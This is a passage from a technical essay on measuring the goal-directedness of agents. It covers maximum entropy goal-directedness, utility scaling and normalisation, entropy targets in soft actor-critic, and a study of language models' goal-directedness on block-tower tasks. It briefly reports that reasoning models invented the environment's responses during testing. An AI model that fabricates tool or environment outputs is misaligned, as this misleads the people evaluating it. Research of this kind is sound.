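The entropy equation also shows that MEG changes with expected utility at the rate β. If the agent's expected utility rises by a small amount δ, the accuracy at the current β rises by βδ, and refitting β adds only an amount of order δ². In the online exchange, MacDermott recalled that MEG increases with expected utility above the level of the uniform policy and decreases below it, and said he should probably add this to the paper. The argument above confirms this for Markov decision processes, since β is positive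 above that level and negative below it. Signed MEG and the fixed-β score therefore both rank agents with the same goal and environment in order of expected utility. Fitting β helps only in comparisons where the goals, environments or units differ.

### The bounds and the disputed proof

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log n over the agent's decisions. The reader in the online exchange objected to an earlier proof of the lower bound, pointing out that predictive accuracy has no lower limit, so an overconfident model can do arbitrarily worse than the uniform policy. MacDermott conceded that the proof was nonsense but maintained that the proposition was true, and corrected the proof.

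The paper's proof now relies on the maximum in the definition. The uniform policy is the most random of all policies, so it is also the most random one with its own expected utility and always belongs to Π(U). The best model in the set must therefore predict at least as well as the uniform policy, so MEG cannot be negative. The upper bound holds because the logarithm of a probability is never greater than zero, so no model can beat the uniform policy by more than the sum of log n.

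An agent that chooses uniformly at random has a MEG of exactly zero, because no model predicts its choices better than the uniform policy. A mouse that always goes left also has zero MEG with respect to cheese, even though its behaviour is completely predictable, because it gets the cheese half the time, as it would by moving at random.

An agent reaches the upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The reader pointed out that this result depends heavily on there being only one such policy, and MacDermott agreed that there is often more than one. In his view, following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal, because the agent is more likely to have done so by accident. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal, and nobody would want to give all of them the maximum score.

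The entropy equation gives an MEG of log(n/k) for a mouse that chooses among n tunnels, k of which lead to equally good cheese, and always finds cheese. The evidence that the mouse is goal-directed therefore weakens as more tunnels lead to cheese. With four tunnels, MEG is 1.386 when one leads to cheese, 0.693 when two do, 0.288 when three do and 0 when all four do.

The reader also doubted whether the score declines smoothly from optimal to nearly optimal policies. For the mouse with two directions, it declines continuously but steeply at first. Mouse A has a MEG of 0.693, compared with 0.685 for a mouse that approaches the cheese 99.9 per cent of the time and 0.637 for one that does so 99 per cent of the time.

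The doubt is better founded when utilities are nearly tied. Suppose a mouse chooses among a piece of cheese with a utility of 1, a piece with a utility of 0.999, and nothing. If it always takes the best piece, its MEG is log 3 = 1.099. If it always takes the slightly worse piece, its expected utility is only 0.001 lower but its MEG is 0.402. If the two pieces were exactly equal, a mouse that always took one of them would score log(3/2) = 0.405. A difference in utility too small to matter can therefore more than double the score. MacDermott's reasoning about evidence partly justifies this, because a mouse that reliably picks the larger of two almost identical pieces does show more discrimination. But an analyst who writes 1 and 0.999 without having measured the difference can produce the jump by accident, and scale invariance does not prevent this.

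### Goals the agent cannot affect

If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decisions to the variables that determine utility, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random of them is the uniform policy, so Π(U) contains only that policy and MEG is zero. For example, a mouse cannot be goal-directed in this sense towards tomorrow's weather, because its decisions do not affect the weather.

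Rajcic and Søgaard test this result with variations on the mouse. In the first there is no cheese, so every way of moving is optimal. They conclude that the behavioural definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but argue that zero is also the highest possible value, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but the equality is harmless if MEG measures evidence, since an observer could not learn from any behaviour in an empty grid whether the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves caution that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the agent lacks it.

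In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the zero result still applies depends on how one formalises the case. The condition about arrows does depend on the formalisation, because one observer may draw an arrow from the movement to the outcome and another may leave it out. But if every outcome has the same utility, MEG is zero with or without the arrow, because all policies then have the same expected utility, which is all the proof requires. An observer could obtain a positive score only by giving different utilities to falling in from the left and from the right, which would mean testing a different goal.

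### When the utility function is unknown

An observer may suspect that an agent has some goal without knowing which. MacDermott and colleagues therefore extend MEG to a class of utility functions by taking the highest MEG of any function in the class. One such class is all utility functions over a chosen set of target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, invariance reduces the infinitely many possible functions to three, which rank getting it above missing it, below missing it, or equal to missing it. The unsigned score is the same for the first two. Mouse B therefore has a MEG of 0.193 with respect to this variable, as before.

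The choice of target matters when an agent follows instructions. Suppose a light signals whether a mouse should approach or avoid the cheese, each half the time, and the mouse always obeys. It gets the cheese half the time, so its MEG with respect to the cheese alone is 0. If the target includes the light as well, a utility function can reward getting the cheese only when the light signals approach, and MEG rises to 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that receive a goal as part of their input.

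If a decision affects a distant variable only through some nearer ones, the agent is provably at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the distant one. Any utility function over the distant variable can be turned into one over the nearer variables by giving each of their values the average utility that follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the same maximum entropy policies are available.

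For example, suppose a mouse that eats the cheese gains weight by the next day with probability 0.7, and one that misses it gains weight with probability 0.3. If gaining weight has a utility of +1 and not gaining has −1, eating has an expected utility of 0.4 and missing has −0.4. At β = 1, mouse A's score would be 0.322 with these expected utilities, compared with 0.566 if eating and missing had utilities of ±1. Its MEG is 0.693 for both the weight and the cheese, because chance only shrinks the scale of the utilities.

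When the class is a neural network with parameters θ, the algorithm adjusts θ as well as β. By the same argument as for β, the slope of the accuracy with respect to θ is

β · [ E_π(slope of U in θ) − E_β(slope of U in θ) ].

MacDermott and colleagues omit the factor β, and their printed update for θ starts from the value of β instead of θ, evidently a misprint. The omission matters more when β is negative, because θ then moves in the wrong direction. The accuracy can have several peaks in θ, so even with both errors corrected, the search may stop at a local one. Its result is therefore a lower bound on MEG. In one of their experiments, the search averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the environment's own reward, although a network able to represent that reward should in principle do at least as well.

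### Restricting or penalising the class

MacDermott and colleagues note that if the class of utility functions is expressive enough, every deterministic policy has maximal MEG with respect to its own actions, because some function in the class fits it. They avoid this by leaving the agent's actions out of the target variables, and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Both remedies limit which functions count, and such limits can make MEG depend on the unit of utility again.

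Rescaling every function in a class never changes MEG, even if each function has a different factor, because rescaling a function doesn't change its score. A simple limit on the size of the utilities doesn't change MEG either, as long as β is free. For mouse B, if the utilities must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the model can use ±0.5 and a β of 1.386, and MEG is still 0.193. With the same limit and β fixed at 1, MEG would be only 0.180.

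Fixed limits cause problems when they restrict the ratios between feature weights. Suppose mice choose between pieces of cheese by weight and distance, and the observer allows feature weights between 1 and 2 per gram of cheese and between −1 and −2 per metre. The class then covers mice that would walk between half a metre and two metres further for one more gram. If the observer records cheese in half-grams and keeps the same limits, the range becomes one to four metres per gram. The first class includes a mouse that would walk 0.6 metres further for one more gram, but the second does not. Limits of −1 to 1 on both features would avoid this, because they allow every ratio in either unit.

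A penalty on the size of the utilities has no effect if β is free and unpenalised. Dividing the utilities by 100 and multiplying β by 100 leaves the policy unchanged but divides a penalty on squared weights by 10,000. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes.

Penalising β as well prevents this but removes the scale invariance. Suppose the model for mouse B has a weight w on a feature that is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the observer subtracts (w² + β²)/20 from the score. The policy depends only on the product k = wβ, and the smallest penalty for a given k is |k|/10. The best penalised score is 0.131. If the observer instead records the feature as +2 and −2, half the product gives the same policy, and the best penalised score rises to 0.160.

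A penalty preserves the invariance if it is the same for U and a·U + b, for any non-zero a and any b. The number of features a utility function uses meets this condition, because rescaling does not turn a zero weight into a non-zero one. The length of the shortest program that computes the function does not quite meet it, because multiplying the function by a constant that is complicated to specify can lengthen the program. Orseau and colleagues use a prior of this kind, which favours utility functions with short programs. An observer can remove the dependence on scale by penalising each function according to the length of the shortest program for any of its rescaled versions.

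## The case for standard units, performance ratios and rankings

MEG tries every value of β, so the unit of utility doesn't matter. An observer could instead keep one value of β and choose the unit by a rule, so that everyone who studies the same mouse gets the same numbers. The observer could also fix how random the model is and leave β free, or drop the softmax rule. The rules for choosing a unit come from economics and research on learned rewards, and fixing the randomness comes from robot training. Researchers designed the methods without softmax specifically to measure goal-directedness or agency.

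### Utilities from 0 to 1

The simplest rule gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Getting the cheese is then worth 1 and missing it 0, whatever numbers the observer started with. At β = 1 the model predicts an approach with probability 0.731, and the fixed-β score is 0.380 for mouse A and 0.180 for mouse B. The two laboratories that used utilities of ±0.1 and ±0.69 therefore agree that mouse A scores higher. The rule divides by the range of the utilities, which is always positive, so it preserves the direction of the preference, and a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores −0.620.

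The observer still has to decide which outcomes count toward the range. Suppose the utility function also assigns −99 to falling into a trap, but the mouse's grid contains no trap. The range over all outcomes grows from 2 to 100, the rescaled difference between getting and missing the cheese shrinks to 0.02, and mouse A's score falls to 0.010. An observer can avoid this by using the range of attainable expected utilities, from the worst policy to the best. No policy reaches the trap, so the score stays at 0.380.

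The possible rules also give different results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the goal is again to gain weight by the next day, and a mouse does so with probability 0.7 if it eats the cheese and 0.3 if it misses it. The table shows mouse A's score at β = 1 for this goal and for the goal of eating the cheese.

| Utilities divided by | Cheese | Cheese, with an unreachable trap worth −99 | Weight gain |
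|---|---|---|---|
| Range of all outcomes | 0.380 | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| Range of outcomes in the choice set | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.180 |
| Standard deviation under the uniform policy | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.322 |
| Range of attainable expected utilities | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

Only dividing by the range of attainable expected utilities gives the same score in all three cases. Chance brings the expected utilities of eating and missing closer together and narrows the attainable range by the same factor. The other rules divide by the spread of the outcomes, which chance does not change.

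The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed dividing by the range within the choice set for choices between lotteries, and called this contextual utility. If the mouse chooses between two certain amounts of cheese, the difference between them is the whole range. The model therefore predicts that the mouse will choose the larger piece with probability 0.731, whether the choice is between 3 grams and 1 gram or between 1.2 grams and 1 gram. The prediction no longer depends on the unit, but it also no longer depends on how much is at stake.

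Rescaling each choice separately, as contextual utility does, causes a further problem when a mouse makes several choices. Suppose a mouse chooses between a piece of cheese worth 1 and nothing, and then between a crumb worth 0.01 and nothing. One mouse always takes the cheese and takes the crumb with probability 0.5, while another always takes the crumb and takes the cheese with probability 0.5. Contextual utility gives both mice a score of 0.260, although the first has the higher expected utility. With a single range for the whole task, the first mouse scores 0.377 and the second scores −0.113.

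One extreme outcome can dominate a single range. If the mouse can actually walk into the trap, the attainable range is 100. Mouse A, which always takes the cheese, then scores 0.245, while a mouse that always runs away from the cheese but avoids the trap scores 0.225. Nearly all of each score comes from avoiding the trap.

Long tasks also lower the score per decision. Suppose mouse A faces the cheese ten times and the observer scales total utility to run from 0 to 1. Each piece is then worth 0.1, so the model predicts nearly random movement, and mouse A's total score for ten perfect choices is 0.488, compared with 0.380 for one. More trials would never raise it above 0.5. If every decision has the same number of actions, the fixed-β score is β · E_π(U) − F(β) + F(0), where F is the part of the accuracy formula that does not depend on the agent. F curves upwards, and its slope at zero is the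 uniform policy's expected utility, so the score cannot exceed β times the agent's gain over random choice. A total range of 1 limits that gain to 1, however long the task is.

Raising β with the number of decisions would correct this, but the observer would have to choose how fast to raise it. Even for a single decision, β = 1 is a convention. With utilities from 0 to 1 and β = 5, mouse A scores 0.686 and mouse B scores −0.314, so mouse B counts as worse than chance again. With standard units, observers who use the same β get the same score, but the units give no reason to choose one β over another.

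### Units borrowed from the comparison of rewards

Researchers who learn reward functions from data have developed more elaborate standard forms. To judge how far a learned reward is from the true one, they usually train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead. If a user ranks three states A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the trained agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

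They therefore compare the rewards directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has to ignore positive rescaling and potential shaping. To remove the shaping, they replace each reward R by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E( γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ),

where S, S′ and A are states and actions that the analyst draws independently from chosen distributions. Raising the potential of state s lowers R(s, a, s′) and raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The final term removes any constant. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions. Correlation does not depend on positive factors, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

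EPIC measures the distance between two rewards and does not predict behaviour, but it contains a standard unit that a softmax model could use. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that dividing each canonical reward by its root mean square and halving the distance between the results gives the same distance. For a single choice with nothing after it, the canonical form only subtracts the average, so the root mean square is the standard deviation. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to getting and missing the cheese, mouse A scores 0.566 at β = 1. If it also gives a weight of 1 per cent to the nonexistent trap worth −99, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 9.9 and the score falls to 0.096.

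Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, because these may become possible when someone uses the reward in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The reason for including impossible transitions also doesn't apply to a score of behaviour in one known environment, since the trap cannot affect what the mouse should do there.

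Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) that use the environment's actual transitions and drop unreachable states. Their canonical form removes S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping. One way to compute it is to pick any policy, such as the uniform one, find its value V(s) in each state, and take

E( R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ),

averaging over the next states S′ that the action can produce. They then divide the result by a norm, a measure of its overall size. One norm they allow is the difference between the highest and lowest expected return of any policy, which is the range of attainable expected utilities.

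Potential shaping and S′-redistribution do not change soft-optimal predictions, so the canonical form matters here only for the size of the unit. Suppose the mouse passes through a chamber on its way to the cheese, and an observer adds 50 for entering the chamber and subtracts 50 for leaving it. Total rewards stay the same, but the largest single reward rises from 1 to 51. An observer who divides by the largest reward without first removing the shaping would lower mouse A's score from 0.566 to 0.019. The shaping does not change the range of attainable returns.

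The choice of norm matters more for the softmax rule than for the theory of STARC. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose by improving its policy according to the wrong reward. These results hold for any norm, because all norms on a finite list of rewards are within constant factors of each other. But a softmax model depends on those factors. For example, the mouse has four combinations of cheese position and movement, each with a canonical reward of +1 or −1. At β = 1, mouse A scores 0.566 if we divide by the largest reward, 0.380 if we divide by the attainable range and 0.219 if we divide by the sum of the absolute rewards.

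Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances between rewards track the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with this loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norm, and it rose to 0.873 when they used the sum of absolute values. With a less suitable combination of norms, EPIC's canonical form reached only 0.052. These results do not settle which norm to use for predicting behaviour, because a norm that tracks such losses well need not give the unit in which β = 1 describes a mouse's behaviour.

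### Fixing the randomness

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the problem of scale as a practical difficulty in training agents. Soft actor-critic is an algorithm that trains an agent to maximise its reward plus its entropy, with the entropy multiplied by a temperature α, which is 1/β. A footnote in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that reward scale is the reciprocal of temperature. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports that a poor temperature can drastically reduce performance, and that the right one varies between tasks and during training.

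They therefore replaced the fixed temperature with a requirement on the entropy:

maximise E( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) subject to E( −log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ≥ H̄ at every step t.

The algorithm raises the temperature α when the policy's entropy is below the target H̄ and lowers it when the entropy is above. The target applies to the entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. In simulated benchmarks, this adjustment worked well on all the tasks without the per-task tuning that a fixed temperature needs.

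For the mouse, an entropy target of 0.500 nats selects the policy that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. Doubling the utilities doubles the temperature but leaves the policy the same. In general, the set of policies that are random enough to meet the target does not depend on the utility function. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number does not change which policy in that set has the highest expected utility. Multiplying them by a negative number would select the policy with the lowest original expected utility, so reversing the preferences still changes the result.

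Constraining expected utility, as MEG does, mostly leads to the same policies as constraining entropy. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 also has the highest expected utility among policies with an entropy of at least 0.500. However, an observer must choose a unit of utility before specifying an expected utility, which isn't necessary when specifying an entropy.

A stated entropy is still a guess about how random the agent is, and the scores depend on that guess. With a target of 0.500, mouse A scores 0.470 and mouse B scores 0.193. With a target of 0.325, the model approaches with probability 0.9, and the scores become 0.588 and 0.148. The score of a mouse that approaches with probability 0.7 falls from 0.054 to −0.071, so it passes a cutoff of zero only with the higher target.

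Setting the target to the agent's own entropy does not help, because entropy measures how random the agent's behaviour is, not how often it succeeds. The lopsided mouse, which errs only when the cheese is on the right, has an entropy of 0.337. A model with that entropy approaches the cheese with probability 0.895. The mouse scores 0.154 under this model and 0.193 under the one that matches its expected utility. A mouse that always goes left has an entropy of 0. The model with that entropy predicts that the mouse will always go to the cheese, so its accuracy is minus infinity if the cheese is ever on the right.

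Equally good actions cause a different difficulty. Suppose two of four tunnels lead to the same cheese. A mouse can choose between those two at random and always succeed, with an entropy of 0.693. A target of 0.500 rules out some successful policies but leaves many others, so the problem no longer has a single solution.

Robots also have continuous controls, whose entropy depends on the unit used to measure them. A uniform distribution over an interval of length L has an entropy of log L, which is negative when L is below 1. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to minus the number of dimensions of the action, for example −6 for a simulated runner with six controls. For each control, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.368. Their actions lie between −1 and 1, so this interval covers 18 per cent of the range. If the same control were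 scaled from −10 to 10, it would cover only 1.8 per cent. The method therefore still depends on a choice of unit, now for the actions rather than the utility.

Reinforcement learning researchers have also questioned the target. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) notes that the usual adjustment holds entropy at the target instead of treating the target as a minimum and maximising entropy above it. Its proposed correction made simulated robots more robust to disturbances, but they sometimes performed worse when there were none. The paper concludes that the field still needs a better theoretical basis for the minimum.

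### Performance as a share of capability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* drops the model of behaviour and compares results. It defines the goal-directedness of an agent with policy π and capabilities c as

GD = [ E(R_π) − E(R_uniform) ] / [ max E(R_πc) − E(R_uniform) ],

where R is the total reward and the maximum runs over the policies πc that an agent with those capabilities could carry out. A value of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A value above 1 would show that someone has underestimated the capabilities.

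The performance ratio stays the same if R becomes aR + b with a positive. Every expected reward becomes a times its old value plus b, so the same policy remains the best available. The numerator and denominator are each a difference of expected rewards, so b cancels within each and a cancels between them. If a is negative, the best policy becomes the worst, so the ratio can change.

Mouse A's ratio is 1. If mouse B could go to the cheese every time, its ratio is (0.6 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.6. If mouse B has a poor nose and can locate the cheese only 80 per cent of the time, 0.6 is the best it can do and its ratio is also 1. Mouse B's policy is the same in both cases, so a score based only on behaviour in this task cannot distinguish a lazy mouse from one with a poor nose.

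An outcome that no policy reaches has no effect on the ratio, but a reachable disaster does. With the trap worth −99 as a third option, random movement has an expected utility of −33, so a mouse that always avoids the trap but never takes the cheese has a ratio of 32/34, or 0.94. The ratio also doesn't reflect how hard the task is. A mouse that always finds cheese scores 1 whether one or three of the four tunnels lead to it. If all four lead to it, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

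Calculating the denominator requires measuring what an agent could have done. The paper does this with tasks that divide into smaller parts. Language models write commands to build towers from three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the Information Gathering task, a model must build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 centimetres.

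In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a model that estimates heights just as carefully during the full task. For each simulation, they take the true heights from a run, add errors sampled from the separate test, and pick the two blocks that now seem tallest. The average true height of these towers over 10,000 simulations estimates what the model could achieve. The baseline is a tower of two random blocks.

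Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The best two-block tower is 17 centimetres high, and a random one averages 15.33. If a model's towers average 16 centimetres and the simulation gives 16.5, the ratio is (16 − 15.33)/(16.5 − 15.33), or 0.57. Replacing the simulation's 16.5 with the best possible height, 17, would give 0.4. Both ratios would be the same if the heights were measured in inches.

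Three more tasks follow the same plan. In Cognitive Effort, the model is told the heights and must work out how to make two towers as close in height as possible. Separate tests measure how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it evaluates them and how well it picks the best. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, while 20 per cent of its actions go wrong at random and 20 per cent of the environment's updates contain irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The Combined task is the same, except that the model is not told the heights.

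In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They did 30 runs for each task, each separate test and each number of blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. The results therefore cover only models available in early 2025, without extended reasoning.

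Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both seemed to fall slightly short in Information Gathering and the Combined task, by margins within the statistical uncertainty. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more often, and then built a poor tower.

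The ratio also differed from plain performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high ratios there because they carried out plans about as well in the full task as in the separate test. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task, which lowered their ratios. The order of the models was roughly the same in all four tasks and, except for the Gemini models, largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in Information Gathering, but they stayed well below its estimated capability.

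The estimate of capability depends on the assumption that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. If mouse B sniffs carelessly in the separate test as well, the observer concludes that it has a poor nose and gives it a ratio of 1. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the assumption holds for these models, since equal carelessness in the small tasks would have made them seem fully goal-directed, and the length of the text they had to process does not explain the drop. It also acknowledges that models must understand how the parts fit together, and that in three of the tasks all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Thirty runs of a few related tasks with blocks are a narrow basis for the paper's suggestion that goal-directedness is a stable trait of a model. Still, it would be surprising for the models to rank similarly across tasks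 if the ratio were mostly noise.

### Counting the best actions

The performance ratio depends on the relative sizes of utilities, whereas the agent model in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) depends only on which actions are best. Orseau, McGill and Legg ask how probable it is that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which maps inputs to outputs. Their ε-greedy agent chooses uniformly among the best actions with probability 1 − ε and uniformly among the rest with probability ε. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best, so the predictions stay the same.

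The error rate ε takes the place of β, but the observer does not have to set it or fit it. Orseau and colleagues average the probability of the observed actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1. For a mouse with two directions that takes the better one k times in T trials, the average is

1 / [ (T + 1) · C(T, k) ],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of T. If mouse B goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, this is 1/101,745. The uniform policy gives the same record a probability of 1/1,048,576, so the agent model does about 10 times better. If mouse A succeeds in all 20 trials, the factor is almost 50,000.

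The formula gives the same value for 4 successes as for 16, because it allows ε above a half, which describes a mouse that prefers the worse direction. Like unsigned MEG, the average therefore treats avoidance the same as pursuit. Limiting ε to values below a half would remove this symmetry.

Orseau and colleagues compare the agent with a device, while the fixed-β score compares it with chance. In their grid world, a device has separate action probabilities for each context, defined by the kind of cell it faces and its last move. For the mouse, suppose the context is the side the cheese is on, so the device has one approach probability for the left and another for the right. If mouse B goes to the cheese in 8 of 10 trials on each side, the device model gives the record a probability of 1/245,025. With equal prior odds and cheese as the only candidate goal, the probability that mouse B is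 an agent is 0.71. If the lopsided mouse goes to the cheese in 10 of 10 trials on the left and 6 of 10 on the right, the device model gives 1/25,410 and the probability of an agent falls to 0.20. The two mice have the same expected utility, so they get the same MEG and the same performance ratio. The comparison with a device distinguishes them because the agent model has a single error rate and fits a mouse with uneven errors poorly.

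The drawback is clear when a mouse chooses among cheese worth 1, cheese worth 0.999 and nothing. A mouse that always takes the slightly smaller piece gets the same probability as one that always takes nothing, since neither ever chooses the best option. Changing 0.999 to 1.001 makes the first mouse a perfect agent. Under the softmax rule with moderate β, the two pieces would have nearly equal probabilities of being chosen. The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer considers, and on the prior probability of each.

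Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not test a particular goal. They ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimising some reward. One procedure draws a policy at random, and another draws a reward function at random and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

G(π) = P(π from a random reward) / P(π drawn at random).

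If both procedures are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns this into p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given policy came from a random reward. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate p, so they don't have to list every policy.

The mouse has four deterministic policies: always approach, always avoid, always go left and always go right. Drawing one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, approaching is optimal for half of all random rewards and avoiding is optimal for the other half. The ratio is then 2 for these two policies and 0 for the others. Doubling all the rewards leaves the ratios unchanged because the same policy remains optimal. But if the reward can also depend on which side the cheese is on, with an independent random value for each combination, all four policies are equally likely to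 be optimal and every ratio is 1. The ratios therefore depend on the distribution of rewards, which the observer chooses.

Mouse B approaches with probability 0.8, which is not optimal for any reward that distinguishes between outcomes. It can count as near-optimal only if the observer sets a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 units, the mouse is near-optimal if the utilities are ±1, because it falls 0.4 short of the best policy, but not if they are ±2, because it falls 0.8 short. To keep the ratio independent of scale, the observer has to set the tolerance as a fraction of the attainable range, which reintroduces the standard units of the softmax approach.

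Xu and Rivera tested classifiers in random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most useful single clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. Xu and Rivera then compared sparse and dense training signals in a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, instead of random and optimal policies. A sparse signal covers only one or ten randomly chosen tokens (words or word fragments) in each text. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations for one set of mathematics problems also separated the two kinds of training on another set, and it ordered the models as expected, from one token to ten to all of them. This last test uses no utility function, so it requires no choice of unit. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary, and because the classifier detects how a model was trained, it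 cannot show whether sparse training makes the model pursue goals more consistently.

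## What scale invariance does not make comparable

Once the unit of utility no longer matters, the two laboratories agree that mouse A, which always goes to the cheese, has a MEG of 0.693, and that mouse B, which goes there four times in five, has a MEG of 0.193. This agreement depends on both mice facing a single choice between two directions. If one mouse makes more choices, has a different list of actions, pursues an easier goal or has a poorer sense of smell, the order of the scores can still change.

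### How many decisions and how many actions

MEG adds up over decisions. If mouse B makes the choice four times, it scores 0.77, more than the 0.69 that mouse A gets for one perfect choice.

MacDermott and colleagues accept this consequence because they treat MEG as evidence, and a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see that evidence. Starting from even odds, one trial with mouse A raises the odds in favour of the fitted model to 2 to 1, and four trials with mouse B typically raise them to 2.16 to 1. The longer record is therefore slightly better evidence that a mouse cares about cheese at all, but it gives no reason to think that mouse B pursues cheese more reliably than mouse A.

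Dividing MEG by its upper bound, the sum of log n over the decisions, corrects for the number of trials but makes the score depend on decisions that have nothing to do with cheese. With this correction, mouse A scores 1 and mouse B scores 0.278, however many trials each has. But if mouse A also makes three idle choices, such as which of two corners to sleep in, its MEG stays at 0.693 while the bound rises to 2.773. Its corrected score then falls to 0.25, below mouse B's.

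The list of actions causes a similar problem. Suppose an observer distinguishes trotting towards the cheese from running towards it. Two of the three actions are then equally good, and mouse A's MEG falls to log(3/2) = 0.405, whichever gait it uses. If the observer instead distinguishes two ways of moving away, only one of the three actions is good, and its MEG rises to log 3 = 1.099.

| Actions listed | MEG, mouse A | MEG, mouse B | Divided by bound, mouse A | Divided by bound, mouse B |
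|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards, away | 0.693 | 0.193 | 1 | 0.278 |
| Two ways towards, one away | 0.405 | 0.044 | 0.369 | 0.040 |
| One way towards, two away | 1.099 | 0.460 | 1 | 0.418 |

If one laboratory splits mouse A's approach and the other splits mouse B's retreat, mouse B scores higher, at 0.460 to mouse A's 0.405. Mouse B still scores higher after both values are divided by the upper bound, at 0.418 to 0.369.

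The scores change because the uniform policy changes. A mouse that chooses uniformly among the listed actions approaches the cheese two-thirds of the time if the list has two ways of approaching and one of retreating, but only one-third of the time if it has one way of approaching and two of retreating.

*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) shows a related problem, which is that agents trained to maximise reward plus entropy favour states with many actions. In one example, an agent can take a direct path or pass through a state with n exits, and all the paths have the same reward. The agent takes the direct path with probability 1/(n + 1), so adding exits makes the direct path less likely. The paper proposes dividing the entropy in each state by its maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of actions available there. The probability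 of the direct path is then 1/3 for any n of 2 or more. It would be 1/2 with a single exit, so the number of actions still matters a little.

This correction doesn't help with the mice. If every state has the same number of actions, dividing the entropy by log n has the same effect as rescaling β. MEG already fits β to the behaviour, so every value in the first two columns of the table stays the same.

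A better remedy is to replace the uniform policy with a description of what the mouse does when it has no goal. Ortega and Braun's decision-maker starts from such a default policy. If the default policy gives approaching a total probability of 1/2, however many gaits the observer lists, mouse A scores 0.693 and mouse B 0.193 in all three rows. An experimenter could measure the default by removing the cheese and recording how often the mouse goes each way at each gait. The right control is less obvious for a trained AI system. It could be the untrained network or the trained system without instructions, and the two may behave differently.

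### Perfect play on easy and hard goals

If MEG measures evidence, a perfect agent should score lower when its goal is easier to reach by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent up one square in addition to its chosen move.

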